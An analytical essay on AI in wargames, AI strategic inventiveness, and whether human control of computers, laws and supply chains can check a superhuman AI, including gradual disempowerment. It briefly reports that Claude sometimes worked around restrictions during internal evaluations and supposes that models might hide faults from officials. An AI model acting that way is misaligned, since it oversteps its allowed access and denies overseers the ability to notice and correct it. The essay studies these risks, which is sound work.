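*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program that runs such games. On each turn, a player describes in words what they would do, and any move possible in real life is allowed. If later turns depend on the result, a moderator decides what happened, and the players respond to the new situation. Language models can act as both the players and the moderator. The CIA (2025) has since recommended wargames with AI so that intelligence officers can practise working with it where real mistakes would do too much harm.

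The published game that comes closest to a test of invention took place in November 2025. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how an early version of ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries. The National Security Institute instructed the model to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, but did not script its moves. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's exclusive economic zone near the Arctic islands of Svalbard. The game's five turns covered about a day.

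When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model replied with several measures at once:

- armed coast guard ships to block the approach
- a protest to the UN Security Council
- an immediate ban on exports of Arctic oil
- staged film that made the inspection look like aggression
- underwater operations that Russia could deny.

The model also made up a legal framework to justify Russia's presence. The framework had no real basis in law, but it sounded plausible enough that the allies argued about how to answer it. The UN protest and the film then divided them further. Some wanted to keep pressing Russia, while others feared losing the public argument.

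The model tried to change what an act meant, as China and the Philippines have done in the South China Sea. The attachés' reactions were a partial test of whether the framing would work, because a framing works by persuading people, and their disagreement did not depend on a referee's ruling. But a few officers with little time to respond are easier to confuse than governments that can consult their lawyers. A real Russian government would also have had to maintain its story after journalists examined the film.

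It is harder to say whether any of these moves was new. Wolfe asked the attachés and outside experts on Russia how plausible the model's behaviour was, and they found that much of it resembled what Russia already does. Asking about plausibility made sense for a study of realism, but a new move would probably have lowered the score, just as French officers in early 1940 would have rated Manstein's plan implausible.

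The experts also found the model too logical and measured. For example, it never made a direct nuclear threat. Wolfe blames this partly on the instructions, which penalised escalation. The model once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no obvious Russian aim.

No published study seems to have had experts rate the novelty of models' proposals in a wargame. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) examined how much models' written answers vary, but variation is not enough to show novelty, because a model could give a different answer every time and still produce only familiar ideas.

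### The adjudication problem

In an open-ended game, a referee also has to decide whether an unfamiliar plan would work. A language model in that role reads only a description of the plan, so it may reward good writing. Suppose a player proposes to stop an enemy's oil exports by persuading insurers to cancel cover for its tankers. A fluent description can make this sound easy even if the insurance contracts forbid it, which an insurance lawyer might know at once.

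Armies had to adjudicate wargames long before computers. Epstein (2026) recounts in *Thumb on the scale* that players of Kriegsspiel in the 1820s settled fights with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement, because the tables were too slow for realistic operations. But umpires' biases affect their judgement. The wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin calls the adjudicator the dominant player, because whoever decides the results controls the reality that everyone else sees.

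Epstein measured how much a referee's freedom matters when the referee is a language model. He took 378 scripted actions from nine runs of a game about a real incident, in which AI agents had broken into the servers of the company Hugging Face. Each action came with arguments for and against it and the player's estimate of its chance of success. The referee set a target number, and a roll of a twenty-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the rolls the same and changed only how the target was set.

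An action that the referee thinks has an even chance of success needs a roll of 11 or more. If a more persuasive description of the same action led the referee to lower the target to 7, the action would succeed 70 per cent of the time.

| Who set the target | Outcomes that changed when the same model judged again |
|---|---|
| A model adjusting a number from the rulebook | 3 to 6 per cent |
| A model using its own judgement | 14 to 16 per cent |

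The two judges were Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Replacing one with the other changed more outcomes than asking the same model twice, by about three percentage points, but nine games are too few to confirm that difference. A panel of four AI judges disagreed with the rulebook on 40 of the 378 outcomes. Most of these disagreements cancelled out, so the total number of successes changed by only eight. The success rate alone therefore hides most of the disagreement, even though a single ruling can change the course of an open-ended game.

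Epstein measured consistency and says that none of his results show which rulings were right. A model that always ruled that the tanker plan worked would be perfectly consistent, even if that ruling was wrong. A rulebook is also the easiest way to achieve consistency, but rulebooks are weakest on moves their writers never considered. Epstein's rulebook can handle any move because it starts from the odds the player claims, but a player could exploit this by claiming better odds.

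Nobody has directly tested whether referee models rate a plausible description above a workable plan. Research on AI judges outside wargaming suggests that they might. Epstein cites Zheng and colleagues, who found a bias towards longer answers in 2023, and Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models tend to rate their own writing more highly. If copies of one model act as both player and referee, the referee may rate a plan highly for the same reasons that the player proposed it.

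Armed forces are already trying out AI in these roles. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first wargame experiment with AI, held that November. According to War Room (2026), a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year. Small Wars Journal describes a game in which officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking each turn and corrected the model when its loss estimates were too optimistic.

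Those officers had tables of missile performance to check against, much as the umpires at the Naval War College had the results of bombing trials, but no such table exists for a fabricated legal claim. Automatic scores can mislead even for conventional plans. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), a test of software that writes military plans, acknowledges that its scoring may reward plans that experts would reject.

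### Failure of strategic imagination

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military plans, doctrine or policy without a safety case. This is a documented argument, open to audit, that a system is safe for a particular use. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to look for faults in AI systems that influence decisions. The paper names five ways in which such games can fail, which in plain words are roughly these:

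- **Decision laundering:** a game lends authority to a decision that nobody has properly examined.
- **Adjudication opacity:** nobody can tell why the referee ruled as it did.
- **Role collapse:** a model stops playing its part, as when a supposed enemy becomes as agreeable as an assistant.
- **Escalation-through-adjudication:** the referee's account of events makes a crisis worse than the players' moves did.
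- **Failure of strategic imagination:** the models keep to familiar moves and miss the one that would matter.

A language model's failure to produce unusual strategies is especially dangerous because it leaves no visible error. A planner who plays a thousand games against a model that repeats the usual moves may conclude that the enemy has no other moves.

The clearest example is League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have repeated history instead of reasoning from the situation in the game. League and Dawson expect that more detailed information about the game world would make a model more willing to try something new, but they have not yet tested this. The aimless UN conference in the Svalbard game may be another example, since it looks like something diplomats usually propose.

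This is weak evidence for a general limit. League and Dawson describe their tests as limited. The model that played Russia was several generations old, and its instructions rewarded caution. More recent models did original research to break into the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, although they could see immediately whether an idea worked. Matlin and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that AI systems were rapidly approaching expert skill in strategic planning and would one day surpass it.

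Human planners also fail in this way, as Gamelin did, so models should be compared with them. Researchers could ask a group of experts to list every move they expect in a crisis, then have officers and models propose moves without seeing the list. Other specialists, not knowing who proposed each move, would judge whether the unlisted ones could work, and a defending team would try to counter them. To prevent models from reciting what they had read about a crisis, researchers could use a real one that happened after the models' training data ended. For instance, they could test whether a model trained only on text from before 2022 would think of freezing Russia's reserves.

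A fair comparison also requires equal preparation. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that when the US Air Force compared AI tools with human planners, both received the same briefing, and both worked with unfamiliar data because the real data were classified.

The US military's "Mindgame" tournament, which pits people against an AI opponent, has no results yet. It is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 (Harper 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). Marines and others will play online battles involving drone swarms and aircraft carriers. The company Strategy Robot built the opponent with methods from computational game theory. The only language model is in a tool that helps the human players review their games. The battles run on Command, a commercial simulation that fixes what each ship, aircraft and missile can do, so neither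 side will be able to use a weapon that the programmers left out.

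## Does strategic inventiveness grow with general intelligence?

No published wargame has measured how inventive an AI system is, so judging whether a more intelligent AI would find more rule changes requires other evidence. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. Almost everyone expects it to help with invention to some extent, but people disagree about how much it helps in a conflict and whether it would keep helping far beyond the human range.

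### The air conditioner in the 11th century

A person who cares only about winning a game of chess could annoy the opponent, promise to lose later games in return for this one, swap pieces while nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Nobody could list every option. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a website about AI safety, explains that this is because every game takes place inside an extremely complicated world. Within the rules of tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy, but a program that got onto the internet could pay a bystander to punch the human.

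The article's name for the extreme case is strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that we don't and can use them to form plans that we wouldn't recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. People in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might have thought of running river water over nearby surfaces. If they had seen a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they wouldn't have known that it could cool anything, because it depends on facts about gases and electricity that nobody had discovered. In Schipper's delegation game, by contrast, player 1 understood the hidden option as soon as player 2 had used it.

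Anyone who concludes that a very intelligent AI would win conflicts by changing the rules has to assume that powerful moves remain undiscovered, that intelligence is what finds them, and that opponents can't survive a move they didn't foresee.

We can safely assume that some powerful moves remain undiscovered. Physicists in 1937 did not know that uranium nuclei could split, and it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first generation with nothing left to find. But people understand some fields well enough to rule things out. Chemists, for example, are confident that no amount of cleverness will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions.

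The air conditioner is weaker evidence that intelligence leads to such discoveries. People in the 11th century had much the same brains as people today, but they lacked nine centuries of measurements, instruments and machine tools. Barak and Edelman make a similar point in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* about Newton, who was no cleverer than Archimedes but lived later and had more earlier work to build on. So the example shows how much an advantage in knowledge helps, but not how quickly a more intelligent player could gain one. More intelligent people might have made the same progress in far less than nine centuries. That is easier to believe of mathematics, which needs little besides thought, than of refrigeration, which required people to build pumps and measure gases.

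Unforeseen moves don't always win. A general with troops in reserve can often survive a surprise. Arbital's article also points out that a program can surprise people just by searching where they find it hard to look, even when it is less competent than they are overall.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares advanced AI to the chess program Stockfish. Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves without playing chess as well as it does, but anybody can predict that it will beat them. The page argues that the same should hold for AIs that act in the real world. But people are confident about Stockfish partly because it has so often beaten strong players from an equal starting position. No AI has a similar record in open conflict, so the comparison assumes much of what it is meant to prove.

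The equal start matters too. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines a superintelligence that has to play chess with only its king and pawns, and loses to a mediocre human. Hoel argues that intelligence often matters less in more complex games, because numbers, positions and resources matter more. Unlike a chess player, though, the weaker side in a real conflict can try to change the rules, as guerrillas have done. Hoel's answer is that the real world often has no shortcut, however intelligent the player.

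### Swedish test scores and long-range strategy

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI could far surpass people at processing information, but doubt that this would help much with long-range strategy. The further ahead a plan reaches, the more it depends on events that nobody can predict, until a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone using a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to be more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive. They also think an AI with long-term plans of its own should be compared with people who have AI engineers and advisers.

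Their evidence comes from Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared the scores of Swedish men in various occupations on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
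| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies and earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that jobs with longer horizons require less of this kind of ability. They argue that if this ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

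The Swedish figures can't support that much. The army's scale runs from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so nobody can score more than two standard deviations above the mean. Doctors also average well below three standard deviations above it, and intelligence is surely useful in medicine. More importantly, an occupation's average shows whom employers and voters choose, not how much better a cleverer person would do the job. Medical schools choose students largely by their marks, while company boards look for experience and parties look for loyalty. Among chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the company, as one would expect if intelligence helped people run large organisations. Barak and Edelman consider whether companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, but find it implausible given how much companies already pay them.

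A more general objection is that differences among people may not predict the effects of much larger gaps. Height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, but a team of ten-year-olds would still lose to them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI progress is not limited to the human level. It notes that Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

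This objection weakens the Swedish evidence without supporting the other side, because if differences among people are a poor guide to superhuman strategists, they can't show that such strategists would be formidable. Barak and Edelman also have an answer to it, since they think people outdid chimpanzees more by passing on knowledge than by being individually clever, and that since the invention of language no single person's intelligence has limited what humanity could achieve. That may be true, but copies of an AI can pool what they learn too, probably faster than people can.

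### Chaos and elaborate plans

Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* gives the argument about prediction a firmer basis. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Today's detailed forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Perfect measurement seems physically impossible, so a superintelligence would face the same kind of limit. Single nerve cells can also behave chaotically, which might make people harder to manipulate, although nobody knows how far chaos affects the brain as a whole.

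Readers of the essay replied that people can manage a chaotic system without predicting it. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Stuart Levey's campaign to isolate Iran was somewhat similar, since he did not need to predict what any one bank would do. Other readers answered that steering a chaotic system takes constant intervention, and that opponents who react quickly can cancel a small push before it grows.

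Both replies seem right. Together they suggest that chaos is a good argument against elaborate schemes, in which each step depends on the one before, but not against inventions such as the air conditioner, which works whatever next week's weather turns out to be.

### Theory against prediction

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, give a different reason to doubt that AI can be inventive. They argue that a language model looks backward because it learns statistical patterns from existing text. People can form a theory that goes beyond the evidence, or even against it, and then run experiments to produce new evidence. Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written by then. They argue that if it were asked about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have called him deluded, because nearly all the texts put the Earth at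 the centre.

Their main example is flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds (23 kilograms) and concluded that people would never fly. The Wright brothers identified three problems they needed to solve (lift, propulsion and steering) and experimented on each.

The example shows that reasoning from past data can go badly wrong, but LeConte was human, so it is weak evidence of a difference between people and machines. Felin and Holweg say in a footnote that future AI systems might be able to reason as people do.

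By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI could go against the prevailing view. Multiplying two square matrices, or tables of numbers, with *n* rows each takes about *n*³ multiplications by the school method. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. By 2024, after decades of work, researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in October 2026 that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and another in November that no method can do better.

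Several mathematicians have since published their own proofs of the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a method that achieves it. A system that could only repeat the majority opinion would have given the exponent as 2.

The November proof also supports Hoel, because it shows that one problem has no shortcut left to find. Even a superintelligence using the best possible method would eventually face about 4.8 times as much work each time the matrices double in size.

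In *LLMs can't jump*, a Google DeepMind paper, Zahavy (2026) argues for a narrower limit that the matrix proofs don't contradict. Zahavy distinguishes abduction, which invents an explanation for a surprising fact, from deduction, which derives consequences from premises, and induction, which finds patterns in many cases. Language models are becoming good at deduction, so a model might well derive the consequences of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from his premises. Zahavy thinks it could not have come up with the premises, because hardly any data pointed to them. Newton's theory had one known anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet. Einstein made progress by imagining physical situations, and Zahavy suggests that models would need something like a simulated physical world to do the same.

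If Zahavy is right, this limit would matter more in physics than in conflict, because few successful rule changes have needed a leap as large as Einstein's. Levey, for example, combined a newspaper story with facts that most bankers knew.

### Models that know only the past

Demis Hassabis has proposed training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, Hassabis had described a version in February 2026 with a cut-off of 1901, in which the system would have to reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers.

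The choice of date matters because the training text for a model with a 1911 cutoff would include Einstein's 1907 suggestion that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, which is part of the leap that interests Zahavy.

Researchers have begun to build models with such cut-offs, some of them for other purposes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so that economists can test forecasts on a model that hasn't seen later text. Ranke-4B has cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, trained on English text from before 1913, and a way to check such models for leaks of later text. The check uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and a correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests that modern text got into the training data. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens*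 reports that researchers are examining whether historical models can retrace famous discoveries.

We could conclude little about AI in general from a failure by one of today's historical models, because these models are weak. GPT-1900, whose training text stops at 1900, scored 23.9 per cent on a standard set of difficult school science questions, about the same as guessing among four answers. Much less text survives from before 1913 than a leading model needs. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (roughly, words), while Felin and Holweg put the figure for leading models in early 2024 at about 13 trillion, or 240 times as many.

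Frisch's question about pure uranium-235 might be a better test of strategic invention than relativity, because it needed no new physics. Researchers could give the published papers on fission to a model with a 1939 cut-off, and a physicist could tell at once whether its output included the same question.

### From noticing to acceptance

To change the rules of a conflict, somebody has to notice that a constraint can be changed, generate options, judge them without a simulator, build what the best one requires, and get other people to accept it. Failure at any step stops the plan. Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance of thinking of a good move and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance of carrying it through. Its overall chance of success is 2 per cent. An adviser who always thought of a good move would raise this only to 20 per cent. This calculation understates the adviser's value in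 one respect, because an adviser with many ideas can pick one that is easy to build and needs nobody's consent.

Noticing depends on attention as well as intelligence, as the many able physicists who overlooked pure uranium-235 showed. The best models can now treat a familiar rule as changeable, at least in Baba Is You, where the rules are in plain view. An episode at OpenAI suggests that noticing may be harder when nobody has said where to look. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November paper on matrices contained another major result, about how much computation it takes to tell whether every item in a list is different. Nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. Whether or not the model recognised what it had proved, more readers would have helped the laboratory more than a cleverer model would.

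Intelligence probably helps more with generating options, though research on people is mixed. Kyung Hee Kim's 2005 analysis of earlier studies found an average correlation of only about 0.17 between IQ and scores on creativity tests, so IQ accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. But the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed Americans who scored in the top 1 per cent on mathematics tests as children, found that those near the top of that group went on to earn more patents and publish more scientific papers than those near the bottom. Changing the rules of a conflict is more like earning a patent than taking a creativity test, because the idea has to work, and creativity tests mostly reward unusual answers. The patents don't measure intelligence alone, though, because these people also had laboratories and universities to work in.

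How developers train AI may matter as much as how intelligent it is. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that most machine learning prepares a single system for problems its designers anticipated. On the difficulty of anticipating inventions, it quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who wrote that "to identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, and unforeseen events remove the ones that can't cope. Lehman and colleagues see no reason why developers could not copy this approach, and varied software agents are easy to make. But evolution finds what works by letting most variants fail, and a country can't fight enough wars to test its plans that way.

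Extra intelligence is therefore least certain to help with judging ideas. Barak and Edelman point out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, could try a move, see what followed and return to the same position, which nobody can do in the real world. They add that if every step of a plan carries some risk of a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as plans get longer. With a 1 per cent risk at each step, about 37 per cent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000.

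Recent evidence fits this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The best conferences also reject most human papers, so it would help to know how human researchers would do on the same assignment. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

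A clever planner without a simulator can sometimes test parts of a plan, as the makers of Stuxnet reportedly did. But a plan that changes the rules usually depends on how a rival government reacts, which is much harder to test.

Kapoor and colleagues discuss building through the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They think the analysis should also ask how to make trials faster. Similarly, a better weapons designer would still have needed Oak Ridge, but might have chosen the best method of separating uranium sooner and made the plant cheaper. Hoel adds that intelligence can't replace missing data, and engineers often get the data only by building something and watching it fail.

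Barak and Edelman are most sceptical about winning acceptance, and write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. A reader who replied to Heninger and Johnson thought the opposite, because ordinary people already manipulate one another all the time without being superintelligent. But if ordinary people can do it, successful manipulation may depend more on practice, nerve and the victim's trust than on intelligence. The dog example is also less discouraging than Barak and Edelman suggest, because owners who can't persuade a dog to give up a bone usually offer it something better or shut it out of the kitchen next time. An AI could do the same only if it had something to offer or could control what the other side had access to.

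## Does human control of the rules offset an AI's advantage within them?

For now, people control nearly everything an AI would need to get its way. They own the computers it runs on and supply the electricity. They also make the rules for the contests it might win, such as lawsuits, takeover bids and wars, and they command the police and armies that enforce those rules. So if an AI is winning a contest, people can change the rules or end the contest.

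This is a serious argument. Guerrillas survive against stronger armies by refusing battles they would lose, and people facing a superhuman AI would start from a much better position, since they also control the environment in which the conflict takes place. But the argument relies on the assumption that people act as one and are always paying attention. In practice, that control is divided among particular companies, agencies and courts, which often disagree.

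### The levers

Restricting an AI's access is the quickest way for humans to change the rules. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026. The company needed nobody's permission to do this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal effect on the outside world.

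A government can also refuse to buy a system and tell its contractors not to use it, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's models in 2026. It can restrict the supply of something AI needs, for example by limiting exports of the chips it runs on. It can also ban particular uses by law. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour.

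The United States has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI of all kinds. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says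 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before any auditing had taken place.

Nobody has yet needed to use force, the last resort, against an AI system, so there is no record of how well it would work.

### What has to hold for a lever to work

Pulling any of these levers stops an AI only if five conditions hold:

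- People notice the problem while they can still do something about it.
- Those whose consent is necessary agree on what to do.
- They are able to do it.
- They still want to when the moment comes.
- The AI, or the people who profit from it, can't route around the action.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lever works only if five conditions hold, and that each holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The lever then works 0.9⁵ of the time, or 59 per cent. With three independent levers, the chance that at least one works would be 93 per cent. But the levers are not independent, because people must notice a problem before they can use any of them. If all three depend on the same act of noticing, the chance falls to 86 per cent, and no number of extra levers can raise it above 90 per cent. This suggests that better monitoring may help more than another emergency power.

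### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how the conditions work in practice, although the target was a company, not an AI. Most of the facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

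The restrictions were easy to notice because Anthropic had written them into its terms of use. The danger that the Pentagon later alleged would have been much harder to notice. An official memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour mid-operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box". The Pentagon does test each new model before approving it. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so any risk it posed would apply to the others too.

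Officials in the administration agreed quickly, and their two announcements came little more than an hour apart. The courts took longer and reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and had denied the company a fair hearing. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation. It thought the financial harm to one company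 mattered less than keeping judges out of the military's choice of AI suppliers during a conflict. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

The rulings differ partly over what the risk was. The California judge relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has it. Katsas's concern about the design could still apply to the next version, which Anthropic would train. Whoever is right about the law, the evidence complicates the argument about human control, because only the military can shut down its copies of Claude, and Anthropic's limits on how the military may use them are only written terms.

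The government was able to stop using Claude, but some parts of it could do so much faster than others. Several agencies began blocking Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The military gave itself 180 days. An agency can block a website in an afternoon, but to replace a component in working military systems, the military has to find where it is used and test a substitute.

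The government's will to act also weakened. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it, less than two months after the president had told every agency to stop using the company's products.

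Finally, contractors had ways around the ban. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government told the California court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under a general licence, the government said, they could even use it to write software for a national security system. Hegseth had originally announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the law he relied on did not allow so broad a ban.

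So a very powerful government only partly shut out a company that obeyed its orders while challenging them in court. This is partly because the United States has courts and limits on what ministers can order, and few people would want to give those up to let the government act faster. Human control of the rules can also loosen the restraints on AI as easily as tighten them. In this case, the government acted against a company that had insisted on limiting its own AI.

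### Rivalry and dependence

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. A company that refuses to sell on safety grounds may lose the contract without changing what the customer does.

States face the same difficulty. Suppose two rivals each use an AI to plan military operations, and each begins to have doubts about it. Each cell in this invented example gives A's payoff, then B's:

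| | B keeps its AI | B switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its AI | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A switches it off | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Whatever the other does, A and B each get one point more by keeping their AI. So both keep their AIs and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both switched off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than one point for keeping the AI would make switching it off the better choice for both. States that control the supply of advanced chips might be able to impose such a penalty, but they would need some way to check who had switched off.

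The table assumes that the doubts are mild. A government convinced that its AI was about to turn against it would switch the AI off whatever the other side did. Rivalry is therefore most dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, as early evidence usually is. The White House Accord reduces the pressure a little by giving six competitors the same deadlines, but it does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

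Dependence on AI weakens human control more slowly. The government called Anthropic a threat to national security while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court, but the requirement makes sense for a customer that can't yet do without the product. The Pentagon could at least turn to other suppliers. If officials came to distrust every advanced model at once, perhaps because all of them had learned to hide the same fault, they would have no comparable replacement and would have to bring back people and methods that might no longer be available.

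### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, takes this argument furthest. It describes how people could lose control of their societies without an AI rebellion, a seizure of power or any single breakthrough. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People in these roles who are unhappy enough can strike, emigrate, vote for someone else or refuse to fire on a crowd.

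If AI does more of this work, institutions need people less. A government that raises most of its revenue by taxing AI companies loses a strong reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer taxes. People's losses of influence also reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money from AI can pay for lobbying and media that favour more AI, and laws that favour AI then increase their earnings. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing this outcome would take substantial effort, including international coordination and research that nobody has yet done.

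On this view, the control argument is wrong about force and ownership. Human command of an army is reassuring mainly because the soldiers are also people, who can refuse orders. If a president commanded an army of machines, a human would still be in command, but everyone else would have lost one way to restrain the president.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises how this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh explain the process. It points out that the gradual scenarios all assume that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption deserves scrutiny because millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for some time, and they might use them to stop the progress. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that voters in one country can't stop progress in another, and that a government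 which stopped first would fear falling behind. But then the outcome depends on how rival states behave, so it is far from inevitable.

Pensioners are another awkward case for the theory. Most of them no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. People evidently don't lose their political influence as soon as they lose their economic role. But pensioners live in societies where most adults still work and expect to retire, and nobody knows what would happen to pensioners' influence if that changed.

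Another objection is that if the machines reliably obeyed their owners, power would pass to a small number of rich people or officials, so humans would still be in control. That might be very bad for everyone else, but it would be oligarchy, a familiar problem that differs from humanity losing control to AI.

### AI that advises on the rules

People can also keep every formal power and let AI decide how they use it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance was harmless, but councillors who don't know that an AI wrote a text have no reason to check it for the AI's mistakes or preferences. A loophole would also be much easier to hide in a long statute.

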